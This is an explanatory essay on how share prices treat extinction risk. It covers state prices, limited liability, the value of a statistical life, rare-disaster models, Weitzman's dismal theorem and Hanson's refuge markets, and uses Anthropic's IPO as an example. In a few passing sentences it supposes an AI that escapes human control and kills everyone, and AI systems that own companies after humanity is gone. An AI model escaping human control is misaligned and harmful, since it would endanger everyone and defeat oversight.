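# What market value leaves out when no investor survives to collect

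## What a share price measures

The market value of a company is the total price of its shares, which is what buyers will pay today for the company's future payments to shareholders. Boards of directors use it to guide their decisions, and many economists read it as a fair measure of what a company adds to the world. That reading depends on conditions that may not hold for a company whose product might endanger everyone. In October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Among the risks to investors, it listed the concern that advanced AI, without enough safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. People still bought the shares, 980 million of which Anthropic offered at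 $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

A buyer could fully believe that warning and still have sound financial reasons to pay $83. Those reasons depend on what the $83 pays for.

### Payments, states and weights

A share is a claim on what remains after a company has met its obligations to workers, suppliers, lenders and tax authorities. Shareholders receive this as dividends, or as the price somebody else pays them for the share. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, a textbook chapter on asset pricing, therefore writes a stock's payoff over one period as next period's price plus the dividend. That next price depends on what the next buyer expects to receive, which includes the price at which that buyer can later sell. An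 investor who means to sell within a year therefore still depends on what the company will pay out long afterwards.

Nobody knows those payments in advance. Economists handle the uncertainty by listing states, where a state is one complete way the future could turn out, with its own probability and its own payments. Border (1984), in *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory*, starts from the simplest version: a finite number of possible states tomorrow, exactly one of which will come about. The price of a share is then a sum with one term for each state:

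price = sum over all states of (probability × weight × payment)

The weight is how much investors value an extra dollar in that state relative to a dollar today. Multiplying the probability by the weight gives the state price, which is what investors pay today for one dollar delivered only in that state.

The weights come from marginal utility, meaning how much a person gains from one more unit of consumption. Someone who is already consuming a lot gains little from a further dollar, and someone who has had to cut back gains more. Cochrane's derivation follows an investor who is deciding whether to buy one more share. Buying it costs some consumption today, and the loss is the price times today's marginal utility. The gain is the payment in each state times marginal utility in that state, averaged over the probabilities and scaled down a little for impatience. The investor goes on buying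 while the gain exceeds the loss and stops when they are equal. Rearranging that equality gives the weight for each state:

weight = impatience factor × (marginal utility in that state ÷ marginal utility today)

Suppose a share will pay $150 next year if the economy booms, $50 if it slumps, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt in an otherwise ordinary year. The investor holds shares in many companies, so this bankruptcy doesn't change their total consumption. The impatience factor is 0.96, and marginal utility is one divided by consumption, which is the logarithmic case of the utility functions Cochrane uses.

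| State | Probability | Consumption (today = 100) | Weight | State price | Payment | Part of share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.50 | 125 | 0.768 | $0.384 | $150 | $57.60 |
| Slump | 0.40 | 80 | 1.200 | $0.480 | $50 | $24.00 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.10 | 100 | 0.960 | $0.096 | $0 | $0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | $0.960 | | $81.60 |

The boom is more likely than the slump, yet a dollar promised for the boom costs 38.4 cents today and a dollar promised for the slump costs 48. The whole difference arises because the investor is worse off in the slump, when consumption is 80, so an extra dollar does more good than in the boom, when consumption is 125. A dollar that arrives in every state costs the sum of the state prices, 96 cents, which corresponds to a safe interest rate of a little over 4%.

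The weights also explain why this share is cheap relative to its average payment. Its expected payment is $95, and a certain $95 next year would cost $91.20 today. The share costs $9.60 less because it pays most of its money in the boom, when investors need it least. A share that instead paid $50 in the boom and $175 in the slump would have the same expected payment but cost $103.20. Investors will pay more than the average payment for it because it works like insurance. Cochrane makes the general point that the discount for risk depends on how an asset's payments move with marginal utility, not on how much they vary on their own.

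The size of these effects depends on how quickly marginal utility falls as people get richer, and nobody can observe that directly. If marginal utility falls with the square of consumption, the weights in the example become about 0.61 for the boom and 1.50 for the slump, and the first share is worth about $76. According to Cochrane, most asset pricing theory is about getting from marginal utility to something economists can measure, such as consumption or the performance of a broad stock index. A share price alone therefore doesn't show how likely investors think each state is. A low price may mean that they consider the bad states likely, put a high weight on money in those states, or expect small payments.

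The bankruptcy row contributes nothing to the price, whatever its weight, because any number times zero is zero. Its probability still matters, since probability given to bankruptcy is no longer available for the states that pay. If the chance of bankruptcy doubles to 20%, and the boom and the slump shrink in proportion, the share falls from $81.60 to about $72.50. (Extinction would enter the sum in the same way, as a row with a payment of zero.)

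### Why the payment stops at zero

A company can owe far more than it owns. Under limited liability, its shareholders do not legally have to make up the difference, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares. A company with $10 billion of assets leaves its shareholders with nothing whether it faces $12 billion of claims or $500 billion. In the second case, unpaid lenders and the people the company has injured bear the other $490 billion. Shareholders receive the company's assets minus the claims against it, or zero if the claims exceed the assets.

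Suppose the bankruptcy in the worked example follows an accident, and the harm exceeds the company's assets by $200 per share. If shareholders had to pay, the last row of the table would show a payment of minus $200, and the share price would fall by $19.20 to $62.40. The $19.20 is what investors would charge in advance for taking on that loss. With limited liability, the loss falls on somebody else, so investors do not charge for it and the price stays at $81.60.

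Limited liability lets people buy small stakes in companies they do not run without putting their houses at risk. Without it, few outsiders would want shares in a large firm. But it also makes the courts less effective at making companies pay for harm. *The New Corporate Governance*, by the economists Hart and Zingales (2022), considers whether class actions could replace regulation by making firms compensate everyone they hurt. It concludes that such suits do not do this in practice, for reasons that include limited liability, the cost of the suits and the difficulty of organising them across several legal systems.

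### The value of a statistical life

The table includes harm to people only if the company ends up paying for it. To compare deaths with dollars, economists use a separate quantity, the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death, expressed per life.

Economists infer the value of a statistical life from choices that people already make. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safer jobs that call for similar skills. Suppose that workers will accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a given year for an extra $1,000 in wages. Together, 10,000 such workers receive an extra $10 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows which worker will die. What buyers pay for safer cars or smoke alarms supports the same kind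 of calculation. The hard part is making sure that the difference in pay or price reflects the danger and not something else, such as unpleasant hours or a shortage of trained people, and that the people choosing had a fair idea of the risk.

Policymakers in the United States value a statistical life at around $10 million, according to Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Jones calculates that, at this value, a person should be willing to give up $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of average output per person.

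The $10 million figure is a rate for small changes in risk, much as 60 miles an hour can describe a car that drives for only ten minutes. It does not mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum. If being alive with wealth *w* is worth *u(w)* to a person, and being dead is worth zero, then for small risks the rate is roughly *u(w)*, which is what the person would lose by dying, divided by marginal utility, which is what one more dollar would add. Richer people have more to lose and gain less from a dollar, so the rate rises with wealth. Multiplying the rate by the risk doesn't work for large risks, because people cannot pay more than they have and each dollar they give up matters more to them than the one before.

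The gap between this figure and a share price can be wide. For example, a safety device might cost a company $5 million and be expected to prevent one death. Measured by the value of a statistical life, the device is worth twice its cost, but it raises the company's market value only if it saves the company more than $5 million in damages, fines, lost customers and other losses.

### The price of the shares and the interests of the people who hold them

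The people who own that company might want the device installed even at a loss. Market value is the price of their shares, while shareholder welfare includes everything they care about, including other people and their own survival. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives an example of a company that can make $150 and cause $60 of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. The clean choice is better for society by $10. A shareholder will vote for it if the weight he puts on the social result, on a scale from zero to one, exceeds five-sixths. But in the paper's model, the same shareholder will pay full price for shares in the dirty company, because he feels responsible only for decisions he takes part in. The dirty company therefore sells for $150 and the clean one for $100. A board that goes by the share price will pollute, even if every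 shareholder would have voted against it.

Economists nonetheless usually treat the two goals as one, and under certain conditions they are right to. Hart and Zingales set out the standard case in their 2022 article. It assumes that no firm is large enough to move prices, that a market exists for every good in every state of the world, and that no company harms anyone without paying for it. A rise in one company's value then makes its shareholders richer and nobody poorer. They can spend the extra money on whatever they care about, so all of them, generous or selfish, favour the higher value. Under these assumptions market value even equals the company's contribution to society, because if the firm vanished, its shareholders would lose exactly that amount and nobody else would be worse off.

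None of the three conditions holds fully. Hart and Zingales consider market power and missing markets minor problems for the argument, but think uncompensated harm defeats it. The best-known defence of maximizing market value despite such harm goes back to a 1970 article by the economist Milton Friedman. The argument is that if shareholders care about the environment, the company can pay out its full profit and each of them can give the money to an environmental charity. They can do anything with the money that the company could have done, so the company may as well earn as much as possible.

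This works for donations, which anyone can make. It fails when the same process produces both the profit and the damage, and the shareholders cannot undo the damage afterwards. Cleaning up the plastic waste of the chemical company DuPont would cost its shareholders a great deal, and each would prefer that the others did it. When the company itself changes its process, every shareholder bears part of the cost and none can opt out.

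Hart and Zingales raised two objections in 2017 to replacing market value with welfare, and both carry some weight. A manager who is allowed to cite ethics can use it as cover for his own interests, which is harder to do when the only test is the share price. And where shareholders disagree sharply about right and wrong, voting may not combine their views in a sensible way, so maximizing market value could be the best rule available. They saw no evidence that this second problem is serious enough to justify keeping the market value rule. However, their 2017 model assumes that the damage falls on other people and leaves the shareholders unharmed.

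## In what sense prices ignore extinction

Human extinction would harm every shareholder, and it would leave nobody to collect a dividend. People often sum this up by saying that markets ignore extinction. They may mean any of three things, one of which is false:

- Share prices do not move with extinction risk at all. This is false, because a higher risk makes it less likely that anyone will receive the company's payments.
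- Share prices fall only by the value of the lost payments, and never by the value of the lost lives. This is true.
- No asset can earn a premium for paying out in an extinction state, meaning a state in which no human being survives. This is also true, because nobody would be there to collect.

### Why the risk lowers prices

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Peter Berezin of the investment research firm BCA Research put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10%, but still advised investors to stay bullish on shares over that year. He reasoned that such a war would bring down the price of everything, so investors could not protect themselves by moving their money. "From a purely financial perspective", he wrote, they should "largely ignore existential risk". He stressed in eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022) that he was not predicting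 that shares would rise in a nuclear war.

The economist Willem Buiter (2022) disagreed, in a column that the news site Daily Maverick republished. He accepted that nobody can hedge against the apocalypse, but argued that a greater chance of annihilation still lowers the fair value of a share, because it makes future payments less likely.

The pricing sum gives the size of the effect. Let δ be extinction risk, the probability of an extinction state over the period considered. Let V be survival value, which is what the company would be worth today if humanity were certain to survive. If extinction, like bankruptcy in the earlier example, takes probability from the other states in proportion, each of them keeps a fraction (1 − δ) of what it would otherwise have had, and the sum becomes:

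price = (1 − δ) × V + δ × 0 = (1 − δ)V

A company that would be worth $1 trillion if humanity survives is worth $900 billion if the risk of extinction is 10%. *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War?*, an article in the finance newsletter The Diff, applies the same arithmetic to a single country. If the risk of a nuclear attack that would wipe out the country's assets rises from almost nothing to 10%, an investor who cares only about money should value those assets at about 90% of their previous value.

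The formula assumes that the company's payments in the surviving states, the weights on those payments and the relative likelihood of those states all stay the same. The assumption about the weights is the most doubtful. People who learn that they may have no future might spend more now, which would change their marginal utility today and therefore every weight, as well as interest rates.

The formula also assumes that the risk is a single event that comes before any payments. If the risk recurs every year, a payment due in year *t* arrives only if humanity survives all *t* years, so its value is multiplied by (1 − δ)^*t*. For example, a company that pays $50 billion a year forever is worth $1 trillion at a discount rate of 5%. An extinction risk of 1% a year cuts its price to $825 billion.

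*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a case in which extinction lowers the probability of some other outcomes proportionally more than others. (AI agents wrote most of the paper, to Chen's specification.) Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that takes income away from the typical investor. If that chance is 1% and no singularity leads to extinction, shares in AI companies trade at 26.5 times their annual dividends, and other shares at 13.3 times. If the chance is still 1% but one singularity in five does, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

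Both groups of companies face the same extinction risk of 0.2% a year, but AI shares lose 23% of their value and the others lose 10%. AI shares lose more because extinction replaces singularities that people would have survived. In those singularities, AI companies pay unusually well, and investors badly need the money because they have lost income. Both prices still fall, which is the direction Buiter described.

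Berezin was right about a narrower question, the price of one asset relative to another. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) compares two assets that pay out on the same date and shows that the ratio of their prices depends only on states in which people are alive to value the money. If one company is worth $1 trillion assuming humanity survives and another is worth $500 billion, a 10% extinction risk reduces them to $900 billion and $450 billion, and the first still costs twice as much as the second. An investor can therefore disregard the risk when choosing between the two companies, but not when choosing between buying shares and spending the money today, because money spent today is certain to do some good.

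### What the price leaves out

Suppose the $1 trillion company can reduce extinction risk from 10% to 9%, perhaps by delaying a product to test it properly. About eight billion people are alive, and in the table each life is worth $1 million, a tenth of the figure American policymakers use.

| | Extinction risk of 10% | Extinction risk of 9% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of the company | $900 billion | $910 billion | $10 billion |
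| Expected deaths | 800 million | 720 million | 80 million fewer |
| Value of those lives at $1 million each | $800 trillion | $720 trillion | $80 trillion |

Before counting lost sales, the delay adds $10 billion to the company's market value, and it is worth $80 trillion to the people whose lives it protects. If the delay costs the company $11 billion in lost sales, a board that maximizes market value will reject it.

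The ratio between the two gains does not depend on the size of the reduction. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion measured by the company's value and $8 trillion measured by the value of lives. The ratio depends on how the company's survival value per living person, $125, compares with the value of a life, so the two gains would be equal only if a life were worth $125.

The $80 trillion is a rough figure. It comes to $10,000 per person, more than many people earn in a year, so a figure based on what people could pay would be lower. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put a far lower value on a life, $50,000, when he considered whether a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. He reasoned that people ask for less money per unit of risk when the risk is very small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the accelerator, rejects this on the ground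 that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. Even at Posner's figure, the cut is worth $4 trillion, 400 times what it adds to the share price.

Every buyer is safer if the company delays its product, whether or not he owns the shares. Owning them brings him only the payments, so he pays only for those and leaves his own life out of the price. Similarly, the shareholder in Hart and Zingales's example pays full price for a polluting company that he would have voted to clean up.

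### Why nothing pays a premium in extinction

Investors pay extra for assets that pay out in a slump. Extinction is worse than any slump, so it might seem that they would pay a great deal for a dollar delivered then. In many standard models, marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, which would give such a dollar infinite weight.

Treating extinction as extreme poverty is a mistake, because another dollar helps a poor person a lot, but after extinction nobody is left to benefit from it. Chen makes a related correction in the human-written preface. The AI agents had set consumption in extinction to zero, but Chen considers it cleaner to leave it undefined. Andrews and Farboodi set the weight on payouts after extinction to zero, presuming that human investors do not value them.

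A contract that pays its holder $1 million if humanity goes extinct would be worth nothing to a buyer, since no holder could collect. Sellers would accept any price above zero, since they would never have to pay. In ordinary markets, a contract that costs nothing and might pay something is called an arbitrage. Traders would quickly bid up the price of such a contract, but the price of this one can stay at zero indefinitely.

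Real assets would not protect investors either. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, observes that governments would very probably default on their debts after a nuclear conflict, "especially if it led to the end of the world", and that shareholders might well lose their property too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, likewise expect that AI that escapes human control would reduce the value of shares to zero "along with everything else". In this sense, the economist Robin Hanson was right to say in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, published on Overcoming Bias, that speculative markets would not price in extinction.

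A weight of zero does not show that a state is bad. Andrews and Farboodi note that the weight could also be zero if AI made everyone so rich that nobody had any use for another dollar. That future and extinction would then both contribute nothing to the pricing sum.

### What the argument takes for granted

Extinction states add nothing to the price only if nobody who can trade today cares about payments made after the last human has died. If somebody does care, the formula needs another term:

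price = (1 − δ)V + δW

Here W is what the company would be worth today if extinction were certain. Setting W to zero requires three premises, each of which could be false.

Investors have no heirs outside humanity. An ordinary death does not make a share worthless, because the owner's children can inherit it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models the difference between one person dying and everyone dying. Suppose that in any year each person has a 2% chance of dying and humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct. In the model, a purely selfish person is indifferent between the two causes of death, and so discounts the future by about 2.1% a year. A family that replaces each member who dies, and values all its members equally, discounts the future by only 0.1% a year, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

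An investor might still want to provide for something that could outlive humanity, such as wild animals. W would then be above zero if something could carry out the investor's wishes. W would probably be small, since animals cannot use dividends and their human trustees would be dead.

A more serious possibility is that AI systems or other successors will own companies. Machines could keep factories running after the last human had died, so a company could keep earning money. That alone would not change today's price if all of today's buyers were human, because they would still place no value on earnings after extinction. The price would change if AI systems that had their own funds and expected to survive could buy shares now, because human shareholders could then sell them the rights to the company's earnings after extinction.

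If W were $1 trillion, the same as V, the company would be worth $1 trillion whatever the extinction risk, and its price would indeed not respond to that risk. If W were $1.2 trillion, the price at a 10% risk would be $1.02 trillion, and every further percentage point of risk would add $2 billion. A board that maximized market value would then have a financial reason to make extinction more likely.

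Andrews and Farboodi state the remaining premise, that people do not value payouts after extinction for their own sake. Some people might value them. For example, a person could take satisfaction today in knowing that a fund will pay machines to preserve a library, even if nobody will ever read the books. That person would pay something for an asset that kept its value after extinction, so such assets could sell at a premium. Many people would have to share this wish and spend a lot on it to affect the price of a trillion-dollar company.

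Even if all three premises failed, the price would not reflect the lost lives, because W only adds another set of payments. The larger W is, the less market value the company loses through extinction, and the weaker its financial reason to prevent it.

### How this differs from other market failures

Pollution is the closest comparison. A company whose factory poisons a river leaves living victims who can sue it and a government that can fine it, so the harm can lower its share price. Even if the company pays nothing, prices reflect some of the damage because houses and fisheries along the river lose value. Anyone who owned those as well as the factory would have a reason to stop the pollution.

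Extinction is also a harm that a company can impose on outsiders, so it is an externality in the broad sense. But its victims cannot collect damages afterwards. It also would not help for the company to buy all their houses and fisheries in advance, since most of what they stand to lose is not property.

Free riding is a separate problem, which the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh describes in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Human survival is a global public good. If one country pays to make extinction less likely, every other country benefits, so each hopes that the others will pay. Leigh finds a similar imbalance in innovation, where more powerful technology brings its maker profits, while the benefits of better safeguards spread to rivals and future generations.

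Common ownership would end free riding among companies, but market prices would still leave out the value of the lives at stake. Suppose that all the world's companies have a combined survival value of $200 trillion. A one-point cut in extinction risk then raises their combined market value by $2 trillion, of which the company in the example gets $10 billion. If the cut costs $20 billion, a single owner of all the companies would pay for it, but that company would not pay for it alone, because most of the gain would go to the other companies. If the cut costs $3 trillion, even a single owner seeking to maximize market value would refuse, and the world's people would go without protection worth $80 trillion to them.

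Some writers blame impatience. Stephen Davies, in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Apocalypse Next* (2024), calls for reforms that would cause a major shift in discount rates and investment horizons. More patient investors would put more weight on distant payments, which would raise V and therefore the reward for reducing the risk. But the effect is limited. If the company paid $50 billion a year for a thousand years, and investors valued the last payment as highly as the first, V would be $50 trillion, and a one-point cut in extinction risk would add $500 billion to the company's market value. This is 50 times the original reward, but still less than 1% of $80 trillion.

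Neglect of future generations cannot explain the gap either, because the $80 trillion counts only people alive now. Leigh calls the unborn "unrepresented stakeholders", who cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Ethicists disagree about whether their absence makes extinction worse. Some hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists, while others also count the loss of all the good lives that would have followed. The second view would make the gap far larger, but the example does not assume it. Leigh also cites calculations by Jones in which people who care only about themselves would want to spend more than 8% of GDP each year on reducing the risk from AI.

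The last alternative is that investors have the probability wrong. Buiter suspected this in 2022, when he wrote that shares might be in an "apocalypse-denial bubble", and Davies charges more generally that markets "do not price risk correctly". The worry is reasonable, because insurers can price house fires from their known frequency, which Leigh gives as about one house in 300 each year, but investors have no record of past human extinctions from which to estimate a probability.

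Suppose investors believe extinction risk is 2% when it is really 10%. They will pay $980 billion for a company that is worth $900 billion. Learning the true risk would lower the price by $80 billion, but it would not increase the reward for safety. Whatever the starting risk, cutting it by one percentage point adds only 1% of V, or $10 billion, to the price, even though the cut is expected to save 80 million people.

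## Catastrophes with survivors and claims that nobody honours

A dollar is worth nothing once everyone has died, but it may be worth a great deal to a few poor survivors. Economists use a number called risk aversion to describe how fast marginal utility rises as people get poorer. In the usual formula, marginal utility equals consumption raised to the power of minus that number. The earlier boom-and-slump example used a risk aversion of 1, while Barro puts the usual range in finance at about 2 to 5.

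At a risk aversion of 4, marginal utility rises 16-fold (2⁴) when consumption halves and 10,000-fold (10⁴) when it falls by 90%. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a disaster next year will kill 999 in every 1,000 people and cut the survivors' consumption by 90%. If the disaster happens, an investor who cares only about himself has a 1-in-1,000 chance of surviving, but a dollar would then be worth 10,000 times as much to him as it is today. Averaged over whether he lives or dies, a dollar in the disaster is therefore worth ten times as much to him as a dollar today. If the disaster would also kill the last person in every 1,000, he values that dollar at nothing.

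The table shows how each risk affects the price of a bond that promises $1 next year. The impatience factor is 0.96, as before, and consumption stays the same if there is no disaster.

| Risk over the next year | Weight on a dollar in the disaster | Price of the bond | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | | 96.0 cents | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 that 99.9% of people die | 9.6 | 96.9 cents | 3.2% |
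| 1 in 1,000 that everyone dies | 0 | 95.9 cents | 4.3% |

The two disasters differ only in whether the last eight million people die, yet the one with survivors raises the price of the bond and the other lowers it.

The middle row assumes that somebody will still pay the bondholders after nearly everyone has died, which is doubtful. It also assumes that the survivors are poor. But a plague that left farms and factories intact might make them richer. Wages in Europe rose after the Black Death, for example. If so, the survivors would value an extra dollar less than people do today.

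### How rare disasters move prices

Economists first studied such disasters to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. In the seven large economies that Barro examined, shares returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills. A standard model that includes only the ordinary ups and downs of the economy predicts a gap of 0.16 points at a risk aversion of 4. It would need a risk aversion of 175 to produce a gap of 7 points.

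In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that investors feared a rare collapse, such as another Great Depression. Few economists were persuaded. Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, counted 49 citations of Rietz's article by the end of 2004, against 597 for the 1985 article by Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott that posed the equity premium puzzle. Barro suspected that economists thought Rietz had assumed disasters too frequent and too deep, so he checked the historical record.

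Barro found 60 cases across 35 countries in the twentieth century in which output per person fell by at least 15%. That is a chance of about 1.7% per country per year. The falls averaged 29%, and the worst, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, reached 64%.

Barro then added these disasters to a model economy in which people live on fruit from trees and eat it all as it ripens. A share is a claim on the fruit. At a risk aversion of 4, the disasters have these effects:

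| | Without disasters | With disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return on bills | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Expected return on shares | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Gap between them | 0.16 points | 3.6 points |
| Share price divided by annual earnings | 9.7 | 19.6 |

Fear of a slump makes people want to save more, which raises the prices of both shares and bills and lowers their returns. Bills usually hold up better than shares in a slump, so investors prefer them and demand a higher return on shares. Company debt makes shares riskier still, and a typical amount of it widens the gap between the two returns to 5.4 percentage points.

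The result depends heavily on risk aversion. At 3 instead of 4, the gap with company debt is only 2.4 points. The depth of disasters matters more than their frequency. A 1% chance that output halves affects prices much more than a 2% chance that it falls by a quarter, because marginal utility rises 16-fold in the deeper slump and about threefold in the shallower one. In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Ursua (2011) later extended the records to 40 countries for output and 28 for consumption, and again matched the average gap with reasonable risk aversion.

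Barro's 2005 paper also included the end of the world as a separate event, with all-out nuclear war and an asteroid collision as examples. Bills and shares would be equally useless then, so a greater chance of it gives people no reason to prefer one to the other, but it does give them less reason to save. In the model, a greater chance has exactly the same effect as greater impatience, raising the returns on bills and shares by the same amount and leaving the gap between them unchanged. In one of Barro's examples, a permanent 1% annual chance of the end of the world lowers the ratio of share prices to earnings from 24.7 to 19.6.

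Investors receive the higher returns only while the world survives. Their expected return, including outcomes in which they lose everything, is the same as before.

Mehra and Prescott objected that interest rates had not followed the fear of nuclear war as Rietz's theory predicted. They argued that the danger must have been greater before the Cuban Missile Crisis than after it. Barro replied that they had confused two fears. The fear that output will halve lowers the safe interest rate, while the fear that the world will end raises it, and a nuclear war might cause either outcome. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because rates could then move in either direction. The main model in Barro's 2006 article leaves out the possibility that the world ends.

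### The dismal theorem

If marginal utility rises steeply enough as people get poorer, even very unlikely disasters might dominate the pricing sum. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman asked how much people should give up today for one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. The answer depends on the average of marginal utility over all possible futures, and his "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which unlikely disasters make that average infinite.

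Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that consumption will fall by 90%. Marginal utility would then be 10,000 times its present level, so this one possibility adds as much to the average as all the ordinary futures together. Suppose also that each further tenfold drop in consumption is 100 times less likely than the one before. A 99% fall then has a probability of one in a million, but marginal utility would be 100 million times its present level, so this fall adds 100 times as much as the ordinary futures. A 99.9% fall adds 10,000 times as much, and so on without limit. The sum stays finite only if each tenfold drop is more than 10,000 times less likely than the one before.

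Weitzman argued that nobody can know that extreme outcomes are this rare. If economic growth follows a bell curve and people know its width, average marginal utility is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of past observations. Allowing for their uncertainty replaces the bell curve with a Student's *t* distribution, in which the chance of an outcome shrinks much more slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Marginal utility grows faster than that chance shrinks, so its average is infinite however many observations people have.

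Critics, including the economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, objected that the infinity comes from the utility function. Nobody can pay more than they have, so what people would pay to avoid a disaster is always finite, though the usual formula can still make it absurdly large. With a risk aversion of 4, the formula implies that someone who faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 99% of their consumption would give up 79% of it to remove the risk. But the workers in the earlier example accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000. People evidently do not treat death as infinitely bad, so the formula must be wrong for consumption close to zero.

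Weitzman anticipated the problem and used the value of a statistical life to limit how bad an outcome could be. This makes the average finite, but its size depends on the limit, and observations of small everyday risks are a poor guide to where to set it.

In the extreme cases, people would also have too little to live on. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would have $40 a year left after a 99.9% fall. If this happened to everybody, humanity would go extinct, and the weight on a dollar would be zero instead of a trillion. The dismal theorem therefore gives no reason to expect share prices to include a large allowance for extinction.

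### What share prices imply about very large losses

Pindyck also tried to learn about catastrophes from market data. He and Neng Wang built a model in which sudden shocks destroy part of the economy's capital. They then worked out how frequent and how large the shocks would have to be to reproduce the behaviour of American share prices, interest rates, consumption and investment between 1947 and 2008. Their answer was a shock about every 1.4 years, with an average loss of around 4%. The chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction *L* of capital within *T* years is:

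probability = 1 − exp(−λ*T*(1 − *L*)^α)

Here λ is the number of shocks per year, 0.734, and α, which is 23.17, controls how quickly shocks become rarer as they get larger. The formula gives a 57% chance that at least one shock in 50 years will destroy 15% or more of capital.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, Hanson applied the formula to much larger losses over two centuries. He also tried a lower α, 6.27, which makes large disasters more likely. Other researchers had estimated that value from historical falls in consumption. The last row of the table follows from the same formula but is not in his post.

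| Share of capital lost in one shock | Chance in 200 years, α = 23.17 | Chance in 200 years, α = 6.27 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 1.6 in 100,000 | 85% |
| More than 80% | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.6% |
| More than 95% | Almost zero | 1 in a million |
| All of it | Zero | Zero |

Depending on the choice of α, the chance of losing half of all capital ranges from almost nothing to 85%, so the method gives little information even about disasters that people would survive. The figures from share prices also fit poorly with history. They imply about a 1-in-7,000 chance of a loss of more than 45% in 200 years, whereas Barro found ten falls in output of 45% or more among 35 countries in a single century. The difference is very large, although output is not the same as capital and the United States was luckier than most of those countries.

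The zeros in the last row follow from the formula whatever investors believed, because (1 − *L*)^α is zero for any positive α when *L* is 1. Hanson accepted that markets would not price in extinction, but asked how likely extinction could be if there is almost no chance of a disaster that destroys 95% of capital. This argument is reasonable for disasters that come in all sizes, such as earthquakes, but less convincing for a full nuclear war or an AI that escapes human control, which might do little damage if people prevented it and enormous damage if they did not. Hanson noted that the method would miss very large disasters that follow a different pattern from small ones.

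He also challenged anyone who thought the chances were higher to buy options that pay off in huge disasters. But such an option is worth buying only if the seller can still pay after the disaster. Its price therefore reflects the chance of a disaster that leaves the financial system working, which may be much smaller than the chance of any huge disaster.

### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson had already looked for something people could buy now that would keep its value until as close to the end as possible. In *Refuge Markets* he proposed tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. It might house about 80 people at all times, including 40 expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers and 30 amateurs. A ticket would entitle its holder to one of the amateur places for a particular period. If a disaster struck during that period, the staff would seal the doors with the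 ticket holder inside.

The price of a ticket would also depend on things unrelated to disasters, such as interest rates and how rich people are. Hanson's later post *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with a nearby resort that is equally plain but gives little protection. The relevant measure is the number of resort tickets people will exchange for one refuge ticket.

Suppose that a stay at either the refuge or the resort is worth $2,000 as a holiday, and that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster during the stay that kills everyone outside the refuge. If buyers value their lives at the American figure of $10 million, the refuge's protection is worth another $1,000, and one refuge ticket trades for 1.5 resort tickets. Hanson would also sell tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, such as a programme to cool the climate artificially. If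 the policy doubled the risk, one of these refuge tickets would trade for two matching resort tickets.

A buyer will pay for a refuge ticket because it protects his own life, whereas a share gives him only money. Ticket prices could therefore reflect dangers that share prices leave out, but only disasters that people in the refuge would survive. If an AI killed everyone, including the people in shelters, a refuge ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket. A policy that made survivable disasters less likely and total extinction more likely would lower the price of refuge tickets relative to resort tickets, so it would look like an improvement.

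The tickets also have practical problems. Some holders would not reach the refuge in time, so Hanson suggests selling several tickets for each place, in order of priority. The staff might also refuse to admit people with valid tickets. Hanson replies that prices would still be useful if there were a good chance of admission, and that advice about a policy would be distorted only if traders expected the policy to affect that chance. Some policies might affect it, for instance by making a violent breakdown of government more likely.

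*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* accepts that refuge tickets might solve the problem of collecting on a bet, but doubts that their prices would be sensible. People are often irrational about extinction, and markets do little to correct them because a trader who ignores a once-in-a-century disaster will usually make money for decades before he is proved wrong. The refuges would also have few places, so the price might reflect the views of a handful of very frightened people unless others could easily bet against them. Hanson concedes that somebody would have to subsidise the refuges because ticket sales would not cover their costs.

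### When people survive but their claims do not

A bet needs people to settle it and something to pay with. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that either could be missing in an extreme future. Extinction removes the people, but a claim can also become worthless while everyone is alive if a government cancels it or money loses its value.

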